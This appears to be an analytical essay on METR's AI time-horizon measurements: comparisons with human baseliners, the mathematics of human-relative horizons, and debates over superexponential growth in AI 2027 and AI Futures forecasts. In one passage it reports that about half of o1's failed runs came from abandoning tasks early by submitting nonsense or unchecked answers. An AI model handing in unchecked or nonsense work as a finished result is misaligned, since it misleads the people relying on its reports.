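If people finish long projects by dividing them into short ones, an agent that can choose the pieces, do each one and check the results might be able to finish a project of any length. Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author of *AI 2027*, has remarked that human skill barely depends on the length of the task. On this view, someone who can run a two-year software project could probably run a four-year one, and length would also stop mattering for an agent that had learned the same general methods.

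METR's human data support a weaker version of this. Baseliners' success fell as tasks got longer, though more slowly than a constant hazard rate predicts, and they had financial reasons to give up early. Success on tasks of up to about a day is also weak evidence about projects lasting years.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks the remark is coming true for one kind of work. His 2026 post *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* is about software engineering (SWE) tasks whose results an agent can easily check. The agent first writes a set of tests, then changes the program, runs the tests and fixes what fails, repeating this as needed. A bad decision rarely ruins the project because a later test exposes it. Greenblatt concludes that an AI with general ability and the ability to recover from errors can have an infinite horizon,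 since it "can just keep noticing and recovering from its mistakes".

He tried this on two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years. The agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work, but the code was low-quality and had a number of bugs. In March 2026 he estimated that the 50% horizon on such tasks was between a month and several years when they need no new ideas.

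Greenblatt expected that 50% horizon to be years or decades by the end of 2026, and the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. Random slips at a constant rate can't produce such a gap, because they always make the 90% horizon about a seventh of the 50% horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of one working year would have a 90% horizon of about 300 hours. A commenter on the post pointed this out and proposed that some tasks contain a trap, a part that needs an idea or judgment the agent lacks. Greenblatt agreed that this was roughly his view. If traps occur in, say, a third of tasks and become no more common as tasks get longer, the agent's success rate levels off at two-thirds. The agent then has an infinite 50% horizon and a short 90% horizon, even though no errors accumulate.

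Another commenter doubted that the horizon on these tasks was so long. He asked how long each person would have to stay on the project if an unlimited number of people could work on it, each taking over from the last. When there are tests and an existing program to copy, a newcomer could pick one failing test, get it to pass within a few days and leave. By that measure the task is a few days long, even though one person would need a year to finish it alone. Greenblatt thought a figure of a few days reasonably likely. He added that an agent able to do such work might be more useful than a horizon of a few days would imply, because AIs are good at picking up a complicated project from written notes.

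Rebuilding the source code of video games is an even clearer case. A finished game is machine code, which a processor can run but people can hardly read. Hobbyists rebuild the source code one function at a time (a function is a small piece of the program that does one job). They write code for the function, translate it into machine code and compare the result with the original. If the two match exactly, that function is done. This work can take teams of volunteers years, and by 2026 hobbyists were using AI for it. It suits AI agents because they can check each function automatically against the original.

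Suppose a game has 10,000 functions that would each take a person two hours, or ten working years in total. An agent that gets a function right on 80% of independent attempts will almost always succeed within five, since the chance of five failures in a row is 0.03%. The comparison catches every incorrect version, so errors don't build up, and a game twice as large takes twice as long. The agent can still fail to finish the project if it gets some function wrong on every attempt.

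This agent's achievement is better described as an unusual amount of work at a horizon of hours or days than as a ten-year horizon. Volunteers had always divided the functions among many people, and METR's definition of a task excludes work that anyone can trivially split. The functions aren't completely separate tasks, though, because they share data and depend on one another.

Much other work has no such natural pieces. Greenblatt's examples are algorithm-heavy software and systems that run many processes at once. Two parts of such a system can each pass all their tests but fail together, because one changes a value while the other is halfway through using it. Fixing this requires someone who understands how the whole system behaves. Similarly, a mathematician can't divide a proof into lemmas without some idea of how the proof will go.

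Dividing the work is therefore one of the difficult steps, and a mistake there affects every piece. Many large human projects also fail because of an early decision about structure. Whether the horizon is infinite for work of this kind depends on how often an agent divides the work badly and whether it notices in time to choose another division.

### Experiments that lengthen tasks

METR's long and short tasks differ in many ways besides length. Some researchers have instead lengthened a task, either by inserting more steps (depth) or by combining it with other, separate tasks (breadth).

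Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built a benchmark called HORIZON on this principle. It measures a task's length by the fewest actions needed to complete it. For example, buying wireless headphones for under $200 on a website takes eight. For work in an operating system or a database, each extension by depth adds a few necessary actions, such as checking permissions or filtering records. Breadth suits websites and simulated robots better. A simulated robot might have to stack some cubes, check that they are still in place, and then align a sphere. The researchers compared GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet in all four settings, collecting more than 3,100 runs.

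In every setting, the success rate declined gradually at first, then dropped sharply until nearly every attempt failed. Success on web tasks collapsed after very few extensions, and success on robot tasks fell steeply almost from the start, while operating-system and database tasks held up longer. If every extension carried the same risk of failure, each would remove the same proportion of the remaining successes, so the largest absolute losses would come first. A slow decline followed by a sharp drop suggests instead that each additional piece is riskier than the one before, whereas an infinite horizon requires the risk to fall.

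HORIZON can't show whether depth or breadth is harder for agents, because the researchers tested each on different kinds of work. The two models date from 2025 and are far weaker than the best agents of late 2026, for which the drop would presumably come later. Its analysis of failures is still relevant to dividing work. Planning errors were prominent, particularly in splitting the task into smaller goals, and the researchers note that these errors often happen early and are hard to reverse. Agents also lost track of instructions from the beginning of the task, even when the text was still available to them.

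Zhao's experiments are narrower but better controlled. A model received a starting number and a list of simple calculations, each using the previous result. The 24-step version was the first half of the 48-step version, so any difference in accuracy on those 24 steps had to come from the longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 problems eight times at each length. It got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when they were the whole task, but in 72% when 24 more steps followed. On steps 19 to 24, the failure rate rose from 1.8% to 13.4%. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, had an accuracy 31.5 percentage points lower on the first 48 steps when the task grew to 96 steps.

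So the assumption that a long task begins like a short one failed for both models. Most of Qwen3-8B's loss came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (the word fragments and digits that a model reads). The loss was smaller when Zhao replaced the chain with independent calculations. Qwen3-8B then got the first 24 right in 99.9% of runs, and doubling the number of calculations lowered accuracy by 3.6 points. Zhao also cites other 2026 work in which combining independent subtasks made a model less accurate on each of them.

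These are small models doing arithmetic without tools, and nobody has yet run the same test on agents doing work that takes people days. But Zhao did test whether dividing the work helps. Qwen3-8B was given steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24, and its error rate returned to about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. The model could do the second half as a separate task when it was given a correct number to start from. In a real project, checks would have to ensure that each piece starts from a correct result.

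## Measuring agents against how often humans succeed

Whether an agent's falling success rate makes it worse than a person depends on how often people fail at the same tasks.

METR recorded its baseliners' failures along with their successes. On the shortest tasks of the 2025 set, which take seconds, METR employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts, or 95%. Outside contractors succeeded in 51% of their attempts on the longer tasks. The paper's appendix counts fewer attempts, which puts their success rate at 62%.

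Because of these failures, the baseliners' own 50% horizon is only about 1.5 hours. Kwa and colleagues had expected about 8 hours, because METR paid people for up to 8 hours per task, and someone with that much time should finish most tasks that take less.

In April 2025, o3 became the first agent to pass the baseliners' 1.5 hours. Less than a year later, Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the lower bound is more than three times the baseliners' figure. An agent can therefore be ahead of people on METR's scale with a horizon of only a few hours. Whether it is really ahead depends on how much weight one gives the baseliners' failures.

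### Why METR sets most human failures aside

METR leaves failed attempts out of its task lengths partly for practical reasons. To use them properly, it would need to estimate how a person's chance of success on each task rises with the time spent, and it typically has only about four attempts per task.

It also suggests that many baseliners failed for reasons that don't apply to an AI model. Some lacked the expertise for the task. Others gave up for no clear reason, perhaps because they were bored or interrupted. Bonuses for success and speed also made it more profitable to move on from a hard task than to persist.

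METR's test on its own code shows how much expertise matters. On one issue, a maintainer wrote an acceptable fix in 20 minutes. A contractor spent 113 minutes on it, and the result still needed changes before METR could use it. The contractor's result is weak evidence of what people in general can do with that problem.

However, METR is stricter with agents. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by OpenAI's o1 and attributed half of them to the agent abandoning the task too early, by submitting either nonsense or an answer it had not checked. Those runs all count against o1. Excusing people who quit out of boredom but not agents that stop too early makes people look better by comparison, even though both leave the task undone. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that some human failures have causes that affect agents too, for example when a task requires a lucky guess.

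The right human success curve therefore lies somewhere between the one METR measured and the one Lifland assumes, in which an expert with unlimited time always succeeds. Where it lies depends on how much time people are given and what they gain by continuing to try.

### Where the two success curves cross

A human-relative horizon replaces the fixed 50% threshold with people's own success rate. It is the task length at which the agent and people succeed equally often. If the agent's success rate falls faster than people's as tasks get longer, the agent succeeds more often than people on tasks shorter than this horizon and less often on longer ones.

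METR's formula makes the crossing easy to calculate. The log-odds of success on a task of length t are β × (log h − log t), where h is the 50% horizon and β the slope. With A for the agent and H for humans, the curves cross at the length t* where the two log-odds are equal:

β_A × (log h_A − log t*) = β_H × (log h_H − log t*)

Collecting the terms that contain t* gives

log t* = (β_A log h_A − β_H log h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

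and subtracting log h_A from both sides gives a form that is easier to interpret:

log(t*/h_A) = β_H × log(h_A/h_H) / (β_A − β_H)

With base-2 logarithms, the left side is the number of doublings between the agent's 50% horizon and the crossing. The numerator is the agent's lead over people at its 50% horizon, in log-odds. The denominator is how much of that lead the agent loses each time task length doubles.

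Suppose people have a 50% horizon of 1.5 hours and a slope of 0.4, roughly like METR's baseliners, and an agent has a 50% horizon of 4.8 hours. On 4.8-hour tasks, the agent succeeds 50% of the time and people 34%, a lead of 0.67 in log-odds. If the agent's slope is 0.6, its lead shrinks by 0.2 each time task length doubles, so the curves cross after 3.4 doublings, near 49 hours. If its slope is 0.45, the lead shrinks by only 0.05 per doubling, and the curves cross after 13.4 doublings, at about 53,000 hours, or 26 working years.

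| Human time of the task | People | Agent, slope 0.6 | Agent, slope 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 74% | 93% | 87% |
| 1.5 hours | 50% | 73% | 68% |
| 4.8 hours | 34% | 50% | 50% |
| 49 hours | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| 1,000 hours | 2.3% | 1.0% | 3.0% |

The success rates of the two versions of the agent never differ by more than about six percentage points in this table, yet one version has a human-relative horizon a thousand times as long as the other's. The version with the longer horizon fails almost twice as often on short tasks. On tasks of 53,000 hours, the agent and people would each succeed about once in 400 attempts, so it hardly matters which is ahead.

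If the agent's slope fell to 0.4, the curves would never cross and the agent would stay ahead at every length. An infinite human-relative horizon is therefore much easier to reach than an infinite 50% horizon, for which METR's formula requires a slope of zero. If the slope fell below 0.4, the curves would cross again at a short task length, and the agent would be ahead only on tasks longer than that.

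### A horizon of 444 billion minutes

*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, got the figure of 444 billion minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 by applying this formula to METR's published curves. The human curve has a 50% horizon of 98 minutes and a slope of about 0.39. GPT-5's curve, with a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and a slope of 0.58, crosses it at 269 minutes, and the curve for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a later OpenAI model, crosses it at 440 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's curve has a slope of 0.40, almost the same as the human curve's, and the two cross at 444 billion minutes, which is more than 840,000 years of work around the clock. At that length, both curves predict a few successes per million attempts.

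The post's author warned against reading much into the number, because a tiny error in either slope changes it enormously. The author also tried a stronger human curve to show how much the result depends on the baseliners. In METR's fit, people succeed on 22% of 16-hour tasks. If better-paid people succeeded on 50%, the human slope would flatten to about 0.26, and Claude's human-relative horizon would fall by a factor of twelve billion, to 35.9 minutes. That would put Claude slightly behind GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose horizon would be 39.4 minutes.

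The author drew a more modest conclusion, that Claude had roughly caught up with the baseliners METR happened to have, which doesn't make it as good as well-motivated engineers. The post's main argument is that METR's usual horizons understate progress towards human level. The author estimates from METR's human curve that people succeed at about 3% of month-long tasks, and sees no reason to require a human-level AI to succeed at 50%. (The 3% matches a month of round-the-clock hours. For a working month of 167 hours, the curve gives about 7%.) The author also pointed out that the stronger human curve delays the date when agents overtake people by less than a year, even though it changes Claude's horizon drastically.

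One commenter suspected that Claude's curve was flat because it did surprisingly poorly on short tasks. The author agreed that Claude was somewhat less reliable on those tasks than the GPT-5 models, but replied that it still did better than the baseliners. The commenter also doubted that agents' slopes were approaching the human slope at all. The ratio of an agent's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon depends only on the slope, and across twelve OpenAI models it had ranged from 3.5 to 6.8 without rising steadily. Claude Opus 4.5, at 10.6, looked like an exception. The author had found a statistically significant but noisy trend among OpenAI's models. Across all companies, the trend was significant only with Claude Opus 4.5 included.

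Later statistical work supports the commenter's doubt. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method, which gives each agent its own slope, with a version in which all agents share one. The shared-slope version predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. This suggests that much of the difference between fitted slopes is noise, though it doesn't prove that every agent has the same slope. The human-relative horizon is extremely sensitive to that noise.

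A shared slope would also change how the human-relative horizon grows. If every agent has a slope of 0.6 and people have 0.4, the formula simplifies to

t* = h_A³ / h_H²

Doubling the agent's 50% horizon then multiplies its human-relative horizon by eight, and the human-relative horizon is always finite. This explains most of another finding in the LessWrong post, that human-relative horizons had doubled every 1.9 months while 50% horizons doubled every 6.8 months. Multiplying by eight is three doublings, so with these fixed slopes the human-relative horizon would double about every 2.3 months, even if the agents' slope got no closer to the human slope.

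The human curve is also least certain for long tasks, where the crossing matters most. In TH1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, so a crossing at 49 hours, let alone at 53,000, depends on extending a line far beyond the tasks that people have attempted.

The same commenter asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50% chance of succeeding at year-long tasks, and whether that person would still fail if given ten years. The author replied that very long tasks on METR's scale might be more like proving a difficult theorem than doing a lot of routine work, in which case failure would be normal. But the question can't be settled without saying when the person has to stop, and METR's success curves don't specify this.

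### Comparing results after a fixed time

*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (Richard Ngo, 2023) defines a t-AGI as a system that beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. The time limit applies only to the experts, and the AI may take as long as it needs. A one-second AGI has to beat people at tasks like recognising objects in pictures. A one-hour AGI has to beat them at tasks like sitting exams and diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at tasks like supervising large projects or writing a new operating system.

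In Ngo's definition, t is the time people are given, whereas in METR's it is the time successful people needed. This removes the difficulty with problems like Fermat's Last Theorem. Most mathematicians given seven years would fail to prove it, so an agent that also fails has not done worse than people.

Ngo's scale also continues past human level, by increasing the number of people instead of the length of the task. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people working together for time t. Ngo thinks a one-year AGI would beat people at basically everything, because longer projects can almost always be broken into parts that don't require knowledge of the whole. He typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats all eight billion people working together for a year.

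A commenter objected that experts bring years of preparation to even the shortest task. A chess grandmaster who looks at a board for one second can draw on a lifetime of play, and a physicist can instantly answer a question that took months of private work to understand. Ngo replied that the months of research are a months-long task, and that testing an AI on the exact questions one expert has been studying isn't a fair comparison. Even so, a test's description has to include how the people prepared, just as METR has to say whether its baseliners already know the code.

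Nobody has tested an AI on "most cognitive tasks". METR's horizons come mainly from software work, though its November 2026 update included some tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the AI evaluations designed by models were useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An agent with a 50% horizon of a week on software tasks is therefore not necessarily a one-week AGI.

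In 2024, METR made a comparison like Ngo's in one narrow field. For RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning research tasks, Hjalmar Wijk and colleagues gave people eight hours to get the best score they could. One task is to minimize the running time of a program that trains a language model, without changing what the program does. Such a task is never finished, but the work can be scored at any time, so the researchers could compare people and agents after equal amounts of time.

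With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the people. With eight hours, people scored slightly higher. With 32 hours in total, spread over several attempts, people scored twice as high as the best agent. The agents made quick progress and then gained little from extra time, while people kept improving. The scores cross somewhere between two and eight hours. Unlike the crossing at 444 billion minutes, this one is within the range the researchers measured, and both agents and people were producing useful work there.

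Agents soon got much closer to people's eight-hour results. The newer version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from late 2024, reached the average human score in 11% of runs, and o3, from April 2025, did so in 40%. If people's scores are spread evenly around their average, a typical person reaches it about half the time. So o3 was already close to the human level on these tasks, and an agent that reached the average 80% of the time would be well above it. Kwa and colleagues caution that the human participants could use AI tools, which may have raised their scores.

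By late 2026, METR was using a fixed time budget to compare AI models as assistants. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a training program, much as in the RE-Bench task, but all of them worked with an AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot on a single task, and it can't show how either model would do against a person working alone.

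### Which comparison still works at parity

The 50% horizon can still be measured when an agent is about as good as people, but no single value of it indicates parity. Parity with METR's baseliners came at 1.5 hours, and parity with people who performed as Kwa and colleagues had expected would come at around 8 hours. The human-relative horizon does indicate parity, but its numerical value is useless near that point because the two slopes are almost equal.

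Reporting the success rates of people and agents side by side, for each range of task lengths that both have attempted, would be more informative. This requires no slopes or extrapolation and depends less on accurate human times. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error in those times, as large as the typical spread between people, would move agents' horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The same error would shift the human curve equally far, so it wouldn't change who succeeded more often on a given set of tasks.

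Success rates don't show how long people kept trying, so comparing agents with people after a fixed time is the best of these measures once agents match or outperform people. It counts people's failures and, if the tasks have graded scores, also shows how far ahead the agent is. Its main weakness is cost. Eight hours of an expert's time is affordable, but for tasks as long as those agents can now do, METR would have to pay several experts for a week or more per task and give each of them a good incentive not to quit early.

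## What an infinite endpoint implies for the growth curve

A horizon that doubles at regular intervals becomes very long but stays finite. If it is 40 hours today and doubles every 3.6 months, it will be about 41,000 hours in three years and 42 million in six. So if human-level AI has an infinite horizon and will exist by some date, the horizon must grow faster than exponentially at some point before then. Growth in which each doubling takes less time than the one before is called superexponential.

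The AI Futures Project argues in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) that some AI will eventually outperform people at every task length, so the time horizon trend must reach infinity in finite time. It warns that this is confusing and depends on how one interprets the horizon. Outperforming people at every length guarantees only that the horizon measured relative to people is infinite. METR's trend uses a fixed success rate, so the inference needs the stronger premise that the AI's success rate never falls below that level, however long the task.

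An infinite endpoint also requires tasks of unlimited length. A 40-hour horizon that doubles every 3.6 months passes 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career, in a little over three years. An agent whose horizon had grown only exponentially could then handle tasks as long as any that people have had time to finish.

Steady progress could still produce a superexponential curve. This would happen, for example, if the agent described earlier kept succeeding on 95% of one-minute tasks while the slope of its success curve fell by 0.1 a year.

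| Year | Slope per doubling | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 30 minutes |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 hour |
| 2 | 0.4 | 2.7 hours |
| 3 | 0.3 | 15 hours |
| 4 | 0.2 | 450 hours |
| 5 | 0.1 | 6,000 working years |
| 6 | 0 | infinite |

The number of doublings between one minute and the horizon is 2.94 divided by the slope, so equal decreases in the slope produce larger and larger increases in the horizon. Lifland's prediction that slopes will flatten implies this kind of growth. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, wrote in December 2025 that data on whether slopes had been improving could change his forecast a lot in either direction. There is little evidence of flattening so far, since a single slope shared by all agents predicts METR's results better than separate slopes do.

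### Doublings that get shorter

Forecasters usually describe superexponential growth with one parameter, d. If the next doubling takes a time D, and each later one takes d times as long as the one before it, then n doublings take

T(n) = D × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d)

When d is below 1, dⁿ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time:

T(∞) = D / (1 − d)

With d = 1, every doubling takes the same time, so growth is exponential. With d above 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and the horizon never becomes infinite.

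Suppose the first doubling takes D = 3.6 months, the doubling time in the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, and each later doubling takes d = 0.9 times as long as the one before. The time horizon then becomes infinite after 3.6/0.1 = 36 months. Going from 40 hours to 2,000 hours, or one working year, takes log₂(50) = 5.64 doublings. That is about 20 months at a constant 3.6 months per doubling, but 36 × (1 − 0.9^5.64), or about 16 months, with d = 0.9.

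| Months from now | Exponential | d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 6 | 127 hours | 133 hours |
| 12 | 403 hours | 576 hours |
| 18 | 1,280 hours | 3,800 hours |
| 24 | 4,100 hours | 55,000 hours |
| 36 | 41,000 hours | infinite |

The two curves differ by 5% after six months and by about 40% after a year. METR's error bars for a single agent have historically spanned a factor of two in each direction. A trend through many agents is more precise than any one measurement, but the analyst also has to estimate the doubling time from the same data. An exponential with a doubling time of 2.9 months starts at 40 hours and reaches 2,000 hours on the same day as the d = 0.9 curve. Between those points, the two never differ by more than about a third. So an analyst with 16 months of data could easily fit a slightly faster exponential to time horizons that were on their way to infinity.

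Small changes in d affect the distant part of the curve much more than the near part. The table gives the months needed to get from a 40-hour horizon to each of three longer ones, with D still at 3.6 months.

| d | 2,000 hours | 80,000 hours | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 39 | never |
| 0.95 | 18 | 31 | 72 |
| 0.9 | 16 | 25 | 36 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 16 | 18 |

### Easier doublings and faster research

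Horizon growth could also speed up because extending tasks that are already long may require few new skills. An agent that can do one-hour tasks may need to learn a lot about planning and debugging before it can do ten-hour ones, while one that can do a one-week project may already have most of the skills for a ten-week project. In his Redwood Research post, Greenblatt expects each doubling to be easier than the last once an agent is general enough. He adds that this stage comes earlier for tasks that are easy to check, because agents can more easily spot and fix their mistakes.

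For people, success on short tasks seems to predict success on long ones. Employers use week-long work trials to choose staff for jobs that last years, and the trials are reasonably informative. But AI agents can already pass many work trials for jobs they can't do, so short tasks may be less predictive for AI.

The flexible success curve that Nguyen and Fithian fitted to METR's data partly tests whether doublings keep getting easier. It shows no sign that they do, only one easy stretch between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, which agents have already passed. It can't rule out another easy stretch at task lengths of weeks or months. Even if there is one, doublings could get easier without the time horizon becoming infinite. The doubling time might fall from 3.6 months to two and then stay there, which would make growth exponential again at a faster rate.

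A third reason for faster growth is that AI may speed up AI research. Doublings would then take less time even if each one required as much progress as the last. Growth could also slow. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) ties horizon growth to the computing power available to AI developers. If computing power grows more slowly, so does the horizon, unless AI starts improving its own software fast enough to compensate.

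All three mechanisms affect the same chart but have different consequences. If research speeds up for a while and then returns to its old pace, the horizon's growth does the same. If the success curve is flattening towards a level above 50%, the horizon becomes infinite even if research never speeds up.

### How the AI Futures Project uses the parameter

The AI Futures model separates these mechanisms by applying d to effective compute instead of calendar time. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, multiplied by the gains from better software. A company can raise it by buying more chips or finding more efficient training methods.

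The model's first milestone is the automated coder, an AI that can replace a leading AI company's entire coding staff. The forecasters guess what time horizon such an AI would have, then extend METR's trend to that horizon to estimate how much effective compute the AI would take. A separate part of the model predicts when companies will have that much effective compute, given their chips, staff and help from AI.

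For example, suppose the next doubling of the horizon requires effective compute to grow by 0.3 orders of magnitude, and each later doubling requires 0.9 times as many orders of magnitude as the one before. The horizon becomes infinite after 0.3/0.1 = 3 orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold increase. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, this takes three years, as in the example above. If growth slows to tenfold every two years, it takes six, and if AI speeds up research, it takes less than three. A slowdown in computing power therefore delays the date when the horizon becomes infinite, but prevents it only if effective compute stops growing before it has increased a thousandfold.

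Forecasts from the model depend heavily on d. In METR's January 2026 note on limitations, Thomas Kwa pointed out that changing d alone can move the forecast for the first automated coder between 2028 and 2050, and that there is little data on d. With the model's original default settings, raising d from 0.92 to 1 moved the forecast for superintelligence from July 2034 to after 2045. With Kokotajlo's settings, a pure exponential delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034. If he also assumed the faster doubling time of recent models, about four months, the forecast was 2030.

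Kokotajlo doubted that one should change d alone. Someone who thinks horizons grow exponentially probably also has a different idea of what a horizon measures, and so of what horizon an automated coder needs. He was unsure whether the required 80% horizon was one month or a hundred years. In the worked example, a horizon of one month is about seven months away on either curve, so d hardly matters. A horizon of a hundred working years is 44 months away on the exponential curve and 26 on the d = 0.9 curve. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo reduced the horizon he required for an automated coder from three years to one.

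A forecast can give early dates without assuming superexponential growth. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) deliberately leaves out both superexponential growth and the possibility of full automation, but it still predicts that AI will do nearly all AI research and development in the early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project has since come to rely less on horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) described two "huge weaknesses" of the original method. It was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, if any finite one does, and people strongly disagreed about how superexponential the trend should be. The August update used horizons as one of three ways to estimate the effective compute needed for an automated coder, alongside AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. The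 three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found mildly encouraging.

The same *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* corrected an error that mixed up two of the mechanisms. The model had set the rate of AI progress equal to what people would have achieved without AI's help. But if AI already contributes to research, some of the recent horizon growth is due to that help. Attributing all the growth to the basic trend and then adding AI's help again made the forecasts too early.

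By November, the project's main conclusion depended little on the infinite-horizon argument. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI able to replace all of a company's human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Its largest single piece of evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. None of the update's simple forecasting methods extrapolates a time horizon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues also ran the full model with its existing range of settings, but kept only the simulations that matched the acceleration they inferred from METR's estimate. The forecast therefore depends mostly on AI speeding up AI research, and someone who rejects the infinite-horizon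 argument could still accept it.

### Whether the endpoint reveals the path

An infinite horizon in three years would require faster than exponential growth at some point before then, but not at any particular time. On the d = 0.9 curve, growth speeds up a little with every doubling, starting now. The horizon could instead double every 3.6 months for 35 months and then jump to infinity, perhaps because of a new training method. METR's measurements would then look exponential until the last month. A constant d is a convenient assumption, but the argument from infinity doesn't support it over other paths.

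The infinity also comes partly from the definition. In the table of falling slopes, the agent improves by the same amount each year, and the horizon grows without limit only because it is inversely related to the slope. The argument that human-level AI has an infinite horizon is about how to describe such an AI once it exists, and it provides no evidence that agents are improving in a way that will produce one.

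In a related objection, one critic argued that if superintelligence requires superexponential growth, and growth so far has been exponential, this could mean either that growth will speed up or that the current trajectory doesn't lead to superintelligence. The argument supports the first conclusion only for someone who already has independent reasons to expect superintelligence by a particular date. Kokotajlo and Lifland think they have such reasons, but a forecaster who uses the date to choose the curve can't then count the curve as further evidence for the date.

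With median settings, *AI 2027*'s original forecast gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder, if growth was superexponential, and September 2028 if it was exponential. The superexponential curve attracted a lot of criticism in 2025, and some of its problems follow from the formula. The time to an infinite horizon, D/(1 − d), doesn't depend on the starting horizon. With D = 3.6 months and d = 0.9, an agent's horizon becomes infinite on the same day whether it starts at 40 seconds or 40 hours. How capable agents are now therefore affects the date only through the estimates of D and d.

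Another critic objected that just before such a curve reaches infinity, the horizon grows by a hundred orders of magnitude within nanoseconds, and no AI could improve itself that much that fast. This isn't a serious obstacle because, as the falling-slope example shows, a tiny change in an agent's success curve can take it from an enormous horizon to an infinite one without an enormous amount of work. But the objection does show that the end of the curve has no practical meaning. In the worked example, the horizon passes the length of a 40-year career after 25 months, and for the remaining 11 months it corresponds to tasks that no person has had time to finish.

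Critics also questioned how *AI 2027* combined the curve with other sources of acceleration. One objected that the forecast shortened doubling times in several places based on much the same intuition. After the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecast, part of the exchange concerned how much AI was already speeding up research. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* explained that the forecast's horizon-based method started from a speedup of 1.1.

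The larger problem was that the old model overestimated how much AI would help research. When the project rebuilt the model in December 2025, the median date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from reducing the effect of AI on research before that milestone. The old model ignored diminishing returns to research and had a bug that exaggerated how much intermediate AIs would help. About one year came from changes to the settings, mostly those for horizon growth, which was still superexponential under the new model's median settings.

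### What the measurements show about the shape

METR's 2025 paper tested the shape of the curve on models released between early 2019 and March 2025. An exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a definite date. This is only weak evidence against the curves that forecasters use. The standard hyperbola, h = a/(T − t), corresponds to d = 0.5, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. With d = 0.9, each doubling takes 90% as long as the last, and the horizon follows a much gentler curve, h = (a/(T − t))^6.6.

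The exponential that METR fitted in 2025, in which the time horizon doubles about every seven months, is also out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes in early 2025, so the best agents would have had a horizon of about eight hours in November 2026 at that pace, but they could do tasks that take people about a work week.

The first signs of the change came earlier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) combined new measurements with the old ones for the earliest models. The doubling time was still 196 days, but the points fit a straight line slightly less well. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports METR's 95% confidence intervals for the doubling time as 162–223 days for 2019 to 2025 and 107–161 days for models since 2023.

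A single superexponential curve can account for this. Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours and the next doubling will take 3.6 months. The horizon has doubled about 16 times since 2019, when GPT-2's was two seconds. Those doublings would have taken less than five years at a constant 3.6 months each, more than 13 years with d = 0.9, and 7.7 years with d = 0.95, which is close to the actual time. The curve with d = 0.95 reaches infinity in 2032.

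But the same history also fits two exponentials, a slow one until about 2024 and a fast one since. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, interprets it this way and attributes the faster growth to reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model on tasks and reward it for success. Companies began spending much more on reinforcement learning in 2024, and they can't keep increasing that spending at the same rate once it takes up most of their computing power. The post therefore predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Kokotajlo favoured the same explanation in December 2025, partly because progress had also sped up on other benchmarks, where nobody expects superexponential growth. He still thought it plausible, though unlikely, that the speedup was the start of the final rise to infinity.

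The slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, but growth had not accelerated much further either. The forum post estimated a doubling time of about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone. The latest figure of 3.6 months is in the same range. If d were 0.9, the doubling time would have been nearly six months in April 2025, when o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes. If d were 0.95, it would have been about 4.5 months, which the data can't exclude. Growth over the last two years therefore looks most like a faster exponential, possibly with a slight upward bend.

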